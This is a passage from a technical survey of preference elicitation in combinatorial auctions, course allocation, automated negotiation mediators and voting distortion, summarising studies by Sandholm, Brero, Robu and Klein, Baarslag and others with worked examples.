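Conen and Sandholm (2002), in *Partial-revelation VCG mechanism for combinatorial auctions*, develop a method they first proposed in 2001. The method uses *rank queries*, which ask a bidder for its favourite bundle, then its second favourite, and so on. The elicitor first tries to give every bidder its favourite. If those bundles overlap, it considers each way of moving one bidder to its next choice, and always continues from the untried combination with the highest total value. The first combination without an overlap is the best allocation,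 because every combination worth more has an overlap.

Hudson and Sandholm give an example with two items, X and Y. Bidder 1 values the pair at 8, X at 4 and Y at 3. Bidder 2 values the pair at 9, Y at 6 and X at 1. Both bidders like the pair best, for a total of 17, but they can't both have it. The next combinations total 14, 13 and 12, and they are also impossible because each gives one bidder the pair and the other bidder one of the same items. The next total is 10, with X for bidder 1 and Y for bidder 2. This allocation is possible and no combination with a higher total is, so it is optimal.

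If no bidder is indifferent between two bundles, a version of the method finds every Pareto-efficient allocation from the ranks alone. It needs values only to pick the allocation with the highest total value. Those values are also enough to calculate the VCG payments.

In Hudson and Sandholm's simulations with two bidders, the share of possible questions that this method asked fell towards zero as the number of items grew. The saving shrank with more bidders, probably because more of the combinations the method considers are impossible. With two bidders and ten items, there are about a million combinations of ranks but only 1,024 ways to hand out all the items. A third bidder raises these to about a billion combinations and 59,049 ways.

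Rank queries are also hard to answer. Hudson and Sandholm call them somewhat unrealistic, since a bidder would probably have to value and sort all its bundles before answering. The method does not benefit from simple preferences either. Even if every item is worth the same to everyone and utilities are additive, it can end up asking for every value.

### Discarding allocations that cannot win

Hudson and Sandholm's auctioneer starts with a list of all possible allocations. It adds up its bounds on the bidders' values to get a lower and an upper bound on each allocation's total value. When one allocation's upper bound is no higher than another's lower bound, it drops the first. It continues until it has proved which allocation is best.

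Hudson and Sandholm show how one answer can eliminate several allocations. Suppose three allocations remain. The first gives bidder 1 bundle S, and the second gives bidder 1 bundle T. Each bundle is worth between 0 and 100 to bidder 1, and both allocations leave bidder 2 with items worth 50. The third gives everything to bidder 2, for a total value of 100. The auctioneer asks bidder 1 for the value of a larger bundle that contains both S and T, and bidder 1 answers 40. Neither S nor T can then be worth more than 40, so the first two allocations are worth at most 90 and the third is optimal.

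How much the auctioneer saves depends heavily on how it picks its questions. With two bidders and ten items, there are 2,046 bundle values to ask for, and an auctioneer that asks in random order ends up asking for nearly all of them. If proving which allocation is best requires exactly nine particular answers, it takes about 1,842 questions on average to get all nine.

Random questions become far more effective if the auctioneer asks a bidder only about bundles that the bidder would receive in some surviving allocation. With ten items, this auctioneer asked for 17% of the values. The share was still falling as the number of items grew, and it stayed level or fell as the number of bidders grew. The rule can exclude useful questions, such as the one about the larger bundle above, but Hudson and Sandholm prove that this at most doubles the expected number of questions.

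Conen and Sandholm had earlier suggested asking about the bundle that appears in the most surviving allocations. In the same tests, this method elicited either about half of the values or all of them, depending on the tie-breaking rule. An answer can affect many allocations without changing their bounds enough to eliminate any. Hudson and Sandholm had better results when they chose questions by how much the answers were likely to tighten the bounds.

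The number of questions can grow even as the percentage of values queried falls. With twenty items, 1% of the values would be more than 10,000 questions per bidder. Hudson and Sandholm's experiments stopped at around ten items, partly because their program stored every allocation separately. Each result is an average over ten sets of randomly generated values. *Constructing and Clearing Combinatorial Auctions Using Preference Elicitation* (Smith, Sandholm and Simmons, 2002) studied an exchange where robots trade tasks, and also found that the share of bids participants had to evaluate fell as the problem size increased.

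### Letting a model choose the questions

Large spectrum auctions are far beyond the reach of these methods. Canada's 2014 auction had 98 items and let each bidder bid on at most 500 of the 2⁹⁸ bundles. Brero, Lubin and Seuken (2019), in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, accept a limit of this kind and give up any useful guarantee of finding the best allocation. Their auction uses only value queries:

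1. It asks each bidder to value some randomly chosen bundles, about fifty in their tests.
2. It fits a separate model to each bidder's answers, which predicts the bidder's value for every other bundle.
3. It computes the allocation with the highest total predicted value.
4. It asks each bidder to value the bundle it would get in that allocation. If the bidder has already done so, the auction looks for the best allocation that gives the bidder a new bundle.
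5. It adds the answers to its data and returns to step 2, until it reaches the limit on questions.

The final allocation depends only on the values bidders have reported, not predicted ones. This is why the auction asks bidders about the bundles they would receive in a single allocation. If it asked each bidder about the bundle with that bidder's highest predicted value, the bundles would probably overlap and couldn't be combined into one allocation. The auction also repeats steps 3 and 4 with each bidder left out in turn, to collect the values needed for VCG payments.

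Brero and colleagues settled on a model that is effectively a 2-wise dependent utility. With 98 items, such a utility has 4,851 unknown amounts, far more than 500 answers can determine. The program therefore picks a utility that fits the answers closely and keeps the amounts small, but it isn't expected to be exactly right.

They compared their auction with the *combinatorial clock auction*, the format that many governments use to sell spectrum. Its auctioneer announces a price for each item and raises the prices of items that too many bidders want. Afterwards, bidders can submit bids on bundles of their own choosing. Brero and colleagues measured *efficiency*, the total value of the chosen allocation as a percentage of the best possible total, in three simulated types of spectrum auction:

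- With 18 licences and interactions that the model can represent exactly, their auction reached 100% after 100 questions per bidder, as did the clock auction.
- With 18 licences whose values depend in a more complex way on which neighbouring licences a bidder holds, the clock auction did slightly better, although the new auction asked 500 questions.
- With 98 licences and ten bidders, the new auction reached 96.4% with 500 questions, compared with 94.2% for the clock auction.

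The bidders in these comparisons were programs that answered truthfully and without error. Exact answers may not be essential, though. Brero and colleagues report that a later version achieved comparable efficiency while letting bidders give upper and lower bounds instead of a single value.

### Why a poor model can find a good allocation

Brero and colleagues prove that only the model's errors on two allocations limit the loss. Let a* be the best allocation and ã the one with the highest predicted total. Write V for an allocation's true total value and Ṽ for its predicted total. Since Ṽ(ã) is at least as high as Ṽ(a*),

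V(a*) − V(ã) ≤ [V(a*) − Ṽ(a*)] + [Ṽ(ã) − V(ã)].

The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the model undervalues the best allocation plus the amount by which it overvalues the chosen allocation. If there are two bidders and the model is within $1 of each bidder's true value in both allocations, the loss is at most $4, even if the model undervalues every other bundle by $1,000.

The auction can correct overestimates more easily than underestimates, because the bidders' next answers reveal when the model has overvalued its chosen allocation. If the model undervalues the best allocation, the auction may never query bidders about it and may end with a worse one.

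Average accuracy is therefore a weak predictor of how efficient a model's chosen allocation will be. Brero and colleagues tested several models on the second type of auction, training them on random bundles before asking any adaptive questions. An additive model trained on the largest set of answers had an average error of 18.9, and its chosen allocation was 78.6% efficient. The 2-wise model trained on the smallest set had a slightly larger average error of 19.5, but its allocation was 86.2% efficient. Additive models can't represent interactions between licences, so they are likely to miss the combinations that make an allocation valuable.

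A more flexible model predicted values better than the 2-wise model but led to worse allocations. With the largest set of answers, its average error was 11.5, compared with 15.1 for the 2-wise model, but its efficiency was 84.7%, compared with 92.6%. This is at least partly because the program found the 2-wise model's best allocation in under a second but did not find the flexible model's within the one-minute limit.

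Soumalias and colleagues trained a neural network on a simulated bidder's answers to 60 value queries about random bundles. Its average error, on a standardised scale, was 0.052 for other random bundles but 0.236 for bundles that the bidder would choose to buy at some set of prices. Accuracy on the second group matters more, because good allocations tend to consist of bundles that bidders want.

### When a missed allocation rewards a lie

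Brero and colleagues give an example of how a bidder can gain from misreporting when an auction misses the best allocation. Bidder 1 values X at 2, Y at 1.1 and the pair at 2. Bidder 2 values each item at 1 and the pair at 2. The best allocation gives X to bidder 1 and Y to bidder 2, for a total value of 3.

The auction uses an additive model and can ask each bidder only two questions. It happens to ask bidder 1 about Y first. If bidder 1 answers truthfully, the auction never asks bidder 1 about X alone. It sells Y to bidder 1 for 1, so bidder 1 gains 0.1. But if bidder 1 claims that Y is worth only 0.9, the auction asks about X next and sells X to bidder 1, also for 1. The lie raises bidder 1's gain to 1 and leads the auction to the best allocation.

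Brero and colleagues reduce this incentive by letting bidders volunteer a limited number of values at the start. Bidder 1 could then report that X is worth 2. In their simulations, they found no way of misreporting that increased a bidder's gain. They can prove that truthfulness is an equilibrium only by assuming that the auction finds the best allocation when everyone is truthful, and that a bidder can't influence what the others would achieve if that bidder were absent.

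### Prices first, values later

Starting with value queries about random bundles is awkward, because a telephone company may have no idea what an arbitrary collection of regional licences is worth, and most of the answers will be of little use. A demand query lets the bidder name the bundle it wants at given prices. *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023) therefore uses demand queries. It fits a model to each bidder's answers and announces the prices at which the models predict that demand is most likely to match supply.

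When a bidder answers a demand query, the auctioneer learns only that the chosen bundle is worth at least its price to that bidder, unless it also asks for values. If the auctioneer allocates items using these lower bounds, an extra question can make the allocation worse. For example, suppose company C values a northern licence at $100 million and has no use for a southern one. Company D values the pair at $10 million and either licence alone at nothing.

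At $6 million per licence, C buys the northern one and D buys nothing. Based on these answers, the auctioneer would correctly give the northern licence to C. It then asks about prices of $1 million for the northern licence and $8 million for the southern one, and D buys both. The auctioneer now knows that the pair is worth at least $9 million to D, but only that the northern licence is worth at least $6 million to C, so it gives both to D. The total value falls from $100 million to $10 million. Asking C what the northern licence is worth would fix the mistake.

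Soumalias and colleagues prove that an extra demand query can eliminate almost all of an auction's efficiency in this way. They also construct auctions in which no number of demand queries guarantees much more than half of the highest possible total value, even if bidders report their true values for every bundle they have asked to buy. In these auctions, the best allocation must give some bidder a bundle that the bidder never chose at any of the prices.

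Their hybrid auction starts with 40 demand queries per bidder and then switches to value queries chosen by Brero and colleagues' method. Efficiency can fall at the switch, because the first value query can raise the auctioneer's estimate for one bundle to its true value while the estimates for other bundles remain at their lower bounds. The auction therefore begins the second stage by asking every bidder to value the bundle they would currently receive. After that, a new allocation can replace the current one only if it is provably at least as good. In the 98-licence simulation, leaving out this question lowered efficiency by 7.3 percentage points at the switch, and the auction needed about 20 more value queries to recover.

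Demand and value queries also complement each other as training data. In the neural network test, a network trained on 40 demand queries and 20 value queries had average errors of 0.037 for random bundles and 0.044 for bundles the bidder would buy. A network trained on 60 demand queries alone had errors of 0.103 and 0.128. It ranked the bundles almost as well as the first network, but its predictions were too high or too low overall, because purchases reveal differences between bundles better than their absolute values.

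The table shows the average percentage of the best total value that each auction lost when it could ask each bidder 100 questions. The hybrid could use 40 demand and 60 value queries.

| Simulated auction | Hybrid | Value queries only | Demand queries with a model | Clock auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 licences, simpler interactions (GSVM) | 0.00% | not reported | 1.77% | 9.60% |
| 18 licences, local interactions (LSVM) | 0.04% | 0.39% | 8.36% | 17.44% |
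| A third model (SRVM) | 0.00% | 0.06% | 0.41% | 0.37% |
| 98 licences (MRVM) | 4.81% | 7.77% | 6.94% | 7.53% |

In the first three simulations, the hybrid needed two value queries after its 40 demand queries to beat the final result of the auction that used 100 demand queries. In the largest simulation, it needed 34. Asking the value queries before the demand queries reduced efficiency by up to 5 percentage points.

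The gain of about two points in the 98-licence simulation could matter a great deal in a real sale. Soumalias and colleagues based their largest simulation on Canada's 2014 auction, which raised $5.27 billion. Two percent of that is more than $100 million.

It is uncertain how much of this gain would remain with real bidders. Simulated bidders answer every demand query perfectly, which in the largest auction means finding the best of an enormous number of bundles. Brero and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people instead concentrated on a few bundles they had picked beforehand, which reduced efficiency by 4% to 11%. That loss is larger than the hybrid's advantage over the other auctions in the largest simulation. Soumalias and colleagues also tuned the models used for value queries separately for each type of bidder in each simulation. An auctioneer would need past data on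 real companies, or a realistic simulation of them, to do the same.

### Correcting students' reports with comparisons

Universities can't ask students how much they would pay for courses, but they can ask them to assign points. Budish and Kessler found that students make mistakes when they do this. Soumalias and several co-authors therefore designed a course-allocation mechanism in 2024 that uses comparison queries to improve on what students report. Like the auctions, it uses a family of neural networks in which adding an item never lowers a bundle's predicted value.

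A single comparison can reveal an error among several reported values. Suppose a student gives finance 80 points, marketing 50, statistics 40 and law 30. Finance and law then total 110 points, and marketing and statistics total 90. If the student nevertheless chooses marketing and statistics, at least one of the four values is wrong or some of the courses interact. If the courses don't interact, the choice shows that the gap between statistics and law is larger than the gap between finance and marketing. The reported gaps were 10 and 30, so the program has to change at least one of them, and further comparisons can help it decide which.

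Comparison queries are more useful in course allocation than in an auction, where the auctioneer also has to compare one bidder's values with another's. A university might give every student a budget of artificial money and let each take the best schedule they can afford. It then needs only each student's ranking of schedules, mainly among the best ones the student could afford.

Correcting points in this way assumes that students choose between schedules more accurately than they assign points. A simulation can build this in by giving simulated students noisy reports and reliable choices. Real students sometimes contradict their own choices, so a program that treated every comparison as certain could replace a correct value with a wrong one.

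### Language models as bidders' proxies

Bidders often know things about their preferences that are hard to express as a list of values. Brero and colleagues suggest that their auction could accept general statements, such as "item A creates strong synergies with all other items". The auctioneer could learn something about the half of all bundles that contain item A from one such statement, but someone has to translate it into a form the auction can use.

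A language model can do this as a *proxy*, a program that questions a bidder and deals with the auction for the bidder, as in the work of Huang and colleagues. The language models that answered for students choosing courses did a similar job.

A bidder who tells a proxy that two licences "work well together" hasn't said whether the pair is worth 5% or 50% more than the two licences separately. The proxy has to ask or guess, and if it guesses, the auctioneer receives a precise number that the bidder never gave. Huang and colleagues tested their proxies on simulated bidders, which have exact values for a proxy to discover. A company that hasn't worked out its values would have to do so before a proxy could report them accurately.

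## Finding efficient deals with a mediator

Negotiators usually exchange offers and counter-offers, each starting from their own favourite contract and conceding slowly. In *Negotiating Complex Contracts*, Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003) explain why this can fail when a contract has many terms that affect one another. The contracts between the two favourites may all be poor, while a very different contract would suit both sides. A neutral mediator, which can be a program, may find that contract by questioning both sides and proposing deals.

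### Cutting a contract into parts

Robu and Klein designed a mediator that looks for the contract with the highest total utility, which is the efficient one when the deal can include a payment. The mediator starts from a *utility graph*, which has a point for each term and a line between two terms if either party cares about their combination.

In the maintenance negotiation, the graph's only line joins parts and technician, so the mediator can decide about call-outs separately. Call-outs add 6 − 4 = 2 to the total, so the mediator includes them. The best of the four combinations of parts and technician includes both, which adds 10 − 5 = 5. The mediator has found the full contract, with a total of 7, by looking at 2 + 4 = 6 options instead of eight.

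If a graph is connected, the mediator has to split it. Suppose the parties are also discussing a repair van, which A values more if there are spare parts on site. Parts now connect the van to the technician. But once the mediator fixes whether the contract includes parts, the best choice about the technician no longer depends on the van. The mediator can therefore find the best contract with parts and the best one without, deciding about the van and the technician separately each time, and keep the better of the two.

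The terms at which the mediator cuts the graph are the *cut set*. If the cut set has c terms and the remaining parts have p₁, p₂, …, pₘ terms, the number of combinations to evaluate is

2^c × (2^p₁ + 2^p₂ + … + 2^pₘ).

The mediator searches each part once for every way of setting the terms in the cut set. In an example from Robu and Klein with eight terms, a cut set of one term splits the other seven into parts of four and three. The search takes 2 × (16 + 8) = 48 evaluations instead of 256. With one term in the cut set and two parts of ten terms, it takes 4,096 instead of about two million.

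With value queries, the procedure is:

1. The mediator combines the two parties' graphs and chooses a cut set.
2. It fixes each term in the cut set as in or out.
3. Within each part, it asks both parties to value every combination, adds their answers, and keeps the combination with the highest total.
4. It adds up the best totals from all the parts.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for every other setting of the cut set, and proposes the contract with the highest sum.

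The mediator can value a combination within one part by asking about a contract that leaves out every term in the other parts. Each answer includes the value of the cut-set terms themselves, so the mediator must count that value only once.

Robu and Klein choose the cuts with hMETIS, a free program that engineers also use to design electronic circuits. The user sets the number of parts, which has to be high enough that each part is small enough to search, but not so high that the cut set becomes too large. For graphs with 1,000 terms, the search took the least computation with about 40 parts of roughly 25 terms each.

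### Which contracts are easy to cut

The effort required also depends on how the links are arranged. Robu and Klein generated three types of graph, each with 50 terms and 50 links. In a *scale-free* graph, a few terms have many links and most have only one or two. In a *small-world* graph, terms link mainly to their neighbours, with a few long-distance links. In a *random* graph, every pair of terms is equally likely to be linked.

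| Type of graph | Terms in the cut set | Average number of utility evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | 2–4 | 60,669 |
| Small-world | 4–5 | 142,336 |
| Random | 8–10 | 806,912 |

Scale-free graphs are the easiest because they split into separate parts once the mediator has fixed the few terms with many links. Even the random graphs need far fewer evaluations than the 10¹⁵ that a complete search requires. The saving shrinks as the number of links grows, and almost disappears if nearly every term interacts with every other.

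Robu and Klein expect many real negotiations to have scale-free graphs, because many networks in commerce and on the web are scale-free. This evidence is indirect, since a network of web pages or customers is not a graph of one company's preferences, and all their tests used randomly generated utilities.

They ran complete negotiations on scale-free graphs with up to 200 terms and estimated the work required for graphs with up to 2,000. They also found that the cut set contained only about 2.5% of the terms in graphs with up to 10,000, and took this as a sign that such negotiations might be feasible. Their formula for the work required suggests otherwise, because the mediator would have to try every possible setting of the cut set, and a cut set of 250 terms has 2²⁵⁰ settings, or about 10⁷⁵. The mediator would need a method that doesn't fix the whole cut set at once. They mention that a recursive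 procedure could reduce the work.

### A hundred questions instead of 60,669

Robu and Klein count every utility evaluation as a query to the agents. But these counts measure the work of one search procedure, not how much information the mediator needs. The calculation below is not in their paper, but it follows from the subtraction method for k-wise dependent utilities.

If the mediator knows the graph, 100 value queries determine an agent's utility function, one for each of the 50 terms and 50 links. The mediator can then do all 60,669 evaluations without asking the agents anything more. A random graph with the same number of links also takes 100 queries per agent, so its 806,912 evaluations add work only for the mediator's computer. If the mediator knew only that terms interact in pairs, but not which pairs, 1,275 value queries per agent would be enough.

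The longer search doesn't protect the agents' privacy either. Its questions include every term by itself and every linked pair, so an agent that answers them all has also revealed its whole utility function. If the answers contained errors, the mediator could use the extra answers to average some of them out, but the procedure assumes exact answers.

In the experiments, cutting the graph reduces the computation needed to find the best contract once the mediator knows the parties' utilities, but it doesn't reduce the number of questions needed to elicit those utilities.

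### Sorting, discarding and merging

Robu and Klein also describe a procedure that uses only comparison queries to look for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of all Pareto-efficient contracts. For each part and each setting of the cut set, the mediator asks both agents to rank the possible combinations. The mediator then goes down one agent's ranking and keeps a combination only if the other agent prefers it to everything kept so far.

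The maintenance contract is small enough to treat as a single part. A's ranking is 111, 011, 110, 101, 100, 010, 001, 000, and B's is 000, 010, 001, 100, 011, 110, 101, 111. The mediator goes down A's ranking:

- It keeps 111, A's favourite.
- It keeps 011, because B prefers it to 111.
- It discards 110 and 101, because both parties prefer 011 to either of them.
- It keeps 100, which B prefers to 011, and 010, which B prefers to 100.
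- It discards 001, because both parties prefer 010.
- It keeps 000, B's favourite.

The frontier therefore has five contracts: 111, 011, 100, 010 and 000. Sorting eight contracts takes at most 17 comparisons, so the mediator needs at most 34 from the two parties together. The mediator can then go down the ranking without asking any more questions.

When there are several parts, the mediator still has to merge their results, and a contract made of efficient parts can be inefficient as a whole. Suppose the mediator in the same example treats call-outs as a separate part. A wants call-outs and B doesn't, so the mediator keeps both options. In the other part, it discards the option of a technician without parts and keeps the other three (neither, parts alone, and both). Merging gives 2 × 3 = 6 contracts, including 110, but both parties prefer 011 to 110. The mediator can't learn this from the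 rankings within each part, because the two contracts differ in both parts, so it has to ask more comparison queries about whole contracts.

The merging step can also produce a huge number of contracts. Ten parts with five efficient combinations each make almost ten million to check. The frontier itself can also be unmanageably large, even if no terms interact. Suppose fifty terms are worth $1, $2, $4 and so on to A, and each costs B half of what it is worth to A. Any contract that is better for A is worse for B, so all of the roughly 10¹⁵ contracts are on the frontier. With value queries, the mediator could decide on each term separately and would include all fifty.

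In Robu and Klein's tests on scale-free graphs with 20 to 100 terms, the comparison procedure took 4 to 5.5 times as many queries as the value procedure. At 5.5 times as many, it would save the agents effort only if a comparison took less than 18% as much effort as a value query. Both procedures are also long searches. For a 50-term graph, the ratio implies at least 240,000 comparisons, whereas the subtraction method takes 200 value queries for both agents together.

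### Comparisons that include a price

The value procedure finds the contract with the highest total utility, while the comparison procedure gives the mediator a frontier of contracts to choose from. In the maintenance negotiation, only contract 111 is efficient once A can pay B, but the mediator can't tell from the rankings which of the five contracts that is.

The mediator can close this gap by including a price in the comparisons, although Robu and Klein don't consider this. To choose between 011 and 111, it names a price for adding call-outs, such as 5. It asks A to choose between 011 and paying 5 more for 111. A chooses 111, because call-outs are worth 6 to it. The mediator then asks B to choose between 011 and receiving 5 more for 111. B also chooses 111, because call-outs cost it only 4. If both parties would make a change at the same price, the change must raise the total.

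The other possible answers are useful too:

- If both parties refuse the change, it would lower the total.
- If only A accepts, the price is too low to settle the question, and the mediator should raise it.
- If only B accepts, the price is too high, and the mediator should lower it.

The mediator can therefore search for a decisive price by bisection. The search takes more questions the closer A's gain is to B's cost, but choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal contracts also does less harm.

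The mediator can prove that 111 is the best of the five contracts by setting suitable prices for whole contracts, such as 12 for 111, 7 for 011, 5 for 100, 2.5 for 010 and 0 for 000. At these prices, A and B would each choose 111 over the other four, which takes eight comparisons to confirm. These are supporting prices of the kind that Nisan and Segal showed every exact procedure must find. The mediator can ignore the contracts it discarded, because each has a lower total than some contract on the frontier.

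Together with the rankings, that comes to at most 42 comparisons, plus any the mediator uses to find the prices. The mediator would need seven value queries, four for A and three for B, if it knew which terms interact. But the comparisons might be easier for a supplier that can tell whether 5 is enough for weekend call-outs without working out their exact cost.

### Mediators that work from votes

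An older approach asks the parties only to vote on proposals. It comes from *single-text negotiation*, in which a mediator drafts one contract and keeps revising it as the parties criticise it. In the version Klein and colleagues tested, the program starts with a random contract. If both agents accept a proposal, the program changes one random term and proposes the result. If either rejects it, the program goes back to the last contract that both accepted and tries another change. When an agent votes, it in effect answers a comparison query about the new proposal and the last accepted contract.

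The simulated contracts had 100 yes-or-no terms, any two of which could interact. When both agents accepted only improvements, the final contract achieved 86% of the estimated highest total utility. The program often stopped at a poor contract because it had trouble finding changes that helped both agents. In one typical negotiation, it found only two.

Agents can avoid this by accepting some losses early. Klein and colleagues used *simulated annealing*, in which an agent accepts a loss of size d with probability e^(−d/T). The "temperature" T starts high, when the agent accepts almost anything, and falls until the agent accepts only improvements. Two agents that used this method reached 98% of the highest possible total utility. But each had a reason not to use it, as the table shows. The values are an agent's utility as a share of the most it could get from any contract.

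| | The other agent accepts only improvements | The other agent accepts early losses |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent accepts only improvements** | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| **The agent accepts early losses** | 0.51 | 0.84 |

An agent gains by accepting only improvements, whatever the other agent does. If both do so, they each get about 0.73 instead of 0.84. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

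Klein and colleagues solved this problem by having the mediator do the annealing. The agents can reject every loss, but early in the negotiation the mediator sometimes continues from a contract they rejected. When the agents could only vote to accept or reject, this worked significantly less well than annealing by the agents. But when they also marked each vote as strong or weak, the result rose to about 99% of the highest total.

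The extra bit helps because it carries some cardinal information. If A strongly accepts a change and B weakly rejects it, the change probably raises the total, so the mediator accepts it. With plain votes, the mediator would know only that the agents disagree. However, a "strong" vote means the same for both agents only because the researchers generated their utilities in the same way and had each mark about half of its votes as strong.

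An agent can exploit this by marking every vote as strong. Against an honest agent, an exaggerator got 0.93 and the honest agent 0.66, compared with 0.84 each when both were honest. Limiting the number of strong votes didn't help, because an exaggerator could save them for the end. The mediator instead counted how often it had accepted a change that one agent wanted and the other opposed, and never let either agent get more than three ahead. An exaggerator then got only 0.78 against an honest agent, less than the 0.84 it would have got by being honest. Against an exaggerator, an agent got 0.81 by being honest and 0.79 by exaggerating. The same pattern held for agents that exaggerated at random or only near the end, but these are simulations and don't rule out other successful ways to lie.

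Annealing agents needed roughly 800 proposals to agree on a contract, while agents that accepted only improvements needed 100. Learning either agent's utility function exactly would take 5,050 value queries, one for each of the 100 terms and 4,950 pairs of terms. The mediator got close to the highest total utility with much less information because it did not learn either agent's utility function.

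### Learning from "better", "worse" and "same"

A mediator can make fewer proposals by remembering what it learns from the agents' answers. In *Multilateral Mediated Negotiation Protocols with Feedback*, Aydoğan, Hindriks and Jonker have each agent say whether a proposal is better than, worse than or as good as the previous one. They assume that an agent's preferences about one term don't depend on the other terms. So if the mediator changes only the destination of a holiday, from Paris to Barcelona, and an agent answers "better", the mediator concludes that the agent prefers Barcelona to Paris whatever the hotel or length of stay.

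The mediator turns these partial rankings into scores between 0 and 1 and looks for the options with the highest product of scores. For example, suppose three friends are choosing between three cities:

| City | First friend | Second friend | Third friend | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Y | 0.66 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Z | 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |

The mediator would propose Y, but the scores are guesses based on rankings. If the first friend liked Z almost as much as X, Z would be the better choice, and answers of "better" or "worse" alone would not reveal this.

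Aydoğan and colleagues compared this approach with mediation based on votes, using a party-planning problem with six terms and 3,072 possible outcomes. With a limit of 50 rounds, their two feedback methods achieved a higher product of the agents' utilities on average. One of them, which finishes with a vote on the most promising contracts, took only 30 rounds. With 500 rounds, annealing agents that only voted did better than either method.

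Some researchers avoid converting rankings into numbers. *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences* (2018) analyses how two parties should bargain when each has only a ranking of the outcomes. It describes rankings as easier to elicit than utilities.

### Paying for each question to the user

Thirty rounds of questions may be acceptable for a program but too many for the person it represents. Several studies therefore penalize a negotiating program for each question it asks its user. These programs bargain directly with the other side, but a program answering a mediator's queries would also need to limit its questions to the user. In the 2020 Automated Negotiation League, a contest for negotiating programs, each program received a partial ranking of the outcomes and could accept a penalty to learn more, according to *Baseline Strategies for the ANAC Automated Negotiation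 League*.

In *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation*, Baarslag and Gerding work out the best way to use value queries. In their example, a program is buying software for its user. The supplier has made a risky offer and a safe one, and has a 50% chance of also accepting an attractive third deal. Having no deal is worth 0.2 to the user, each question reduces the user's payoff by 0.2, and the program may agree only to deals whose value it has asked about.

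| Deal | What the program knows about its value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0 to 1 | 0.37 |
| Attractive | 0.8 to 0.9, if the supplier accepts | 0.325 |
| Safe | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.30 |

A deal's *threshold* is the guaranteed utility at which asking about the deal would break even. The risky deal's threshold is 0.37, because if the program already had that much guaranteed, the expected gain from asking would equal the 0.2 utility lost by asking. The best policy is to ask about the deal with the highest threshold first, and to stop once the program has something better than every remaining threshold. So the program starts with the risky deal. If the answer is above 0.325, it accepts that deal. Otherwise, it asks about the attractive deal and proposes it. It never asks about the safe deal, even though that deal has the same average value as the risky one.

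This rule is optimal if the deals' values are independent of one another. In simulations of 200 negotiations with ten possible outcomes each, it beat asking at random, asking about everything, and asking about the deals with the highest expected value. Questions stopped being worthwhile when each cost about 0.65, where the best conceivable deal was worth 1.

A program can often decide which deal to propose without knowing exact values. In *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017), the program asks the user yes-or-no questions such as "Is this deal worth more than 0.75?" Suppose one deal is worth 0.7 and another is equally likely to be worth anything from 0.5 to 1. If the other side would accept either, the program should propose the uncertain deal, which is worth 0.75 on average. Asking whether that deal is worth more than 0.75 raises the average result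 by 0.0375, to 0.7875, because the program can switch to the known deal if the answer is no. If the other side had only a 50% chance of accepting each deal, the question would add about 0.009, because a user's opinion of a deal matters less when the deal is less likely to happen.

In tests on three standard negotiation problems, this program did significantly better than one that asked no questions, as long as a question cost less than 6% of the highest possible utility. It also did better than programs that chose the questions whose answers were hardest to predict. Those questions gave the program more information about the user, but often about deals that would never have happened.

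In *Optimal Value of Information Based Elicitation During Negotiation*, Mohammad and Nakadai (2019) let the program ask about any level, which amounts to choosing any standard gamble, instead of picking from a fixed list. In ten negotiation problems with 11 to 1,001 outcomes, this produced slightly better deals on average but took more computing time when there were many outcomes.

Ordinary comparisons between outcomes can also be enough. In *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models*, Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag tested a program that negotiated over ten options and assumed that its user would value similar options similarly. When questions carried no penalty, it asked 10.03 on average, less than half of the 22 needed to guarantee a full ranking of ten options in an arbitrary order. It achieved a utility of 7.66, where 8 was the most its negotiating strategy could achieve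 with full knowledge of both sides. When each question reduced the final utility by 3%, it asked 1.82 on average and still achieved 6.54 after the deductions. A program that asked random questions achieved 4.80 even without a penalty.

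## Group decisions made from comparisons, with and without a few values

Voters usually report a ranking of the options or just a favourite, so the group chooses without knowing how much anyone cares. Suppose 51 of 100 voters value option a at 0.51 and option b at 0.49, and the other 49 value a at 0 and b at 1. The majority picks a, for a social welfare of 51 × 0.51 = 26.01. Option b would have given 51 × 0.49 + 49 = 73.99, or 2.84 times as much.

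Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced a measure of this loss in 2006. The *distortion* of a voting rule is the worst-case ratio of the best possible social welfare to the welfare of the outcome the rule chooses. A rule with a distortion of 1 always chooses the best option. If each person's values add up to 1, majority voting between two options has a distortion of 3. The worst case is a near-tie in which the winner's supporters are almost indifferent and everyone else puts all their value on the loser.

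One value query per voter corrects the mistake in the example. If the elicitor asks each voter how much their favourite is worth to them, the supporters of a answer 0.51 and the supporters of b answer 1. The reported values total 26.01 for a and 49 for b, so the elicitor chooses b even if it counts all other values as zero. Adding utilities across voters always requires that one person's units be comparable with another's.

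### What rankings alone guarantee

Rankings guarantee nothing if voters' values can be any size, because one voter might care a billion times as much as all the others together. Most researchers therefore assume that each voter's values are never negative and add up to 1.

Even then, the guarantee is weak. Suppose there are m options and the group picks the one with the most first-place votes. At least 1/m of the voters rank the winner first, and each of them values it at 1/m or more, so its average value is at least 1/m². No option's average value can exceed 1, so the distortion is at most m². With ten options, the rule guarantees only 1% of the best possible welfare. According to *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), no deterministic rule can improve on m² by more than a constant factor.

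A rule that chooses partly at random can do better on average, with distortion that grows only as √m. But a group may not want to leave an important decision to chance, and asking for a few values can achieve as much without randomness.

### Adding a few value queries

Amanatidis and colleagues let the elicitor start with every voter's complete ranking and then ask each voter for a few values. In their simplest method, the elicitor asks each voter for the values of their top λ options and picks the option with the highest total reported value. The distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1)/λ, even if voters' values don't add up to 1.

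With one query per voter, the bound is m. A voter values any option the elicitor didn't ask about at most as much as their favourite. So the best option's missing values add up to no more than the reported values of the other m − 1 options, none of which has a higher reported total than the winner. No method limited to one value query per voter can guarantee a bound better than order m when values can be any size.

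Asking from the top of the ranking down becomes inefficient when there are many options. A second method uses bisection to choose its questions. Suppose a committee has to pick one of the 1,024 bundles that ten items can form, and one member's favourite is worth $320 to that member:

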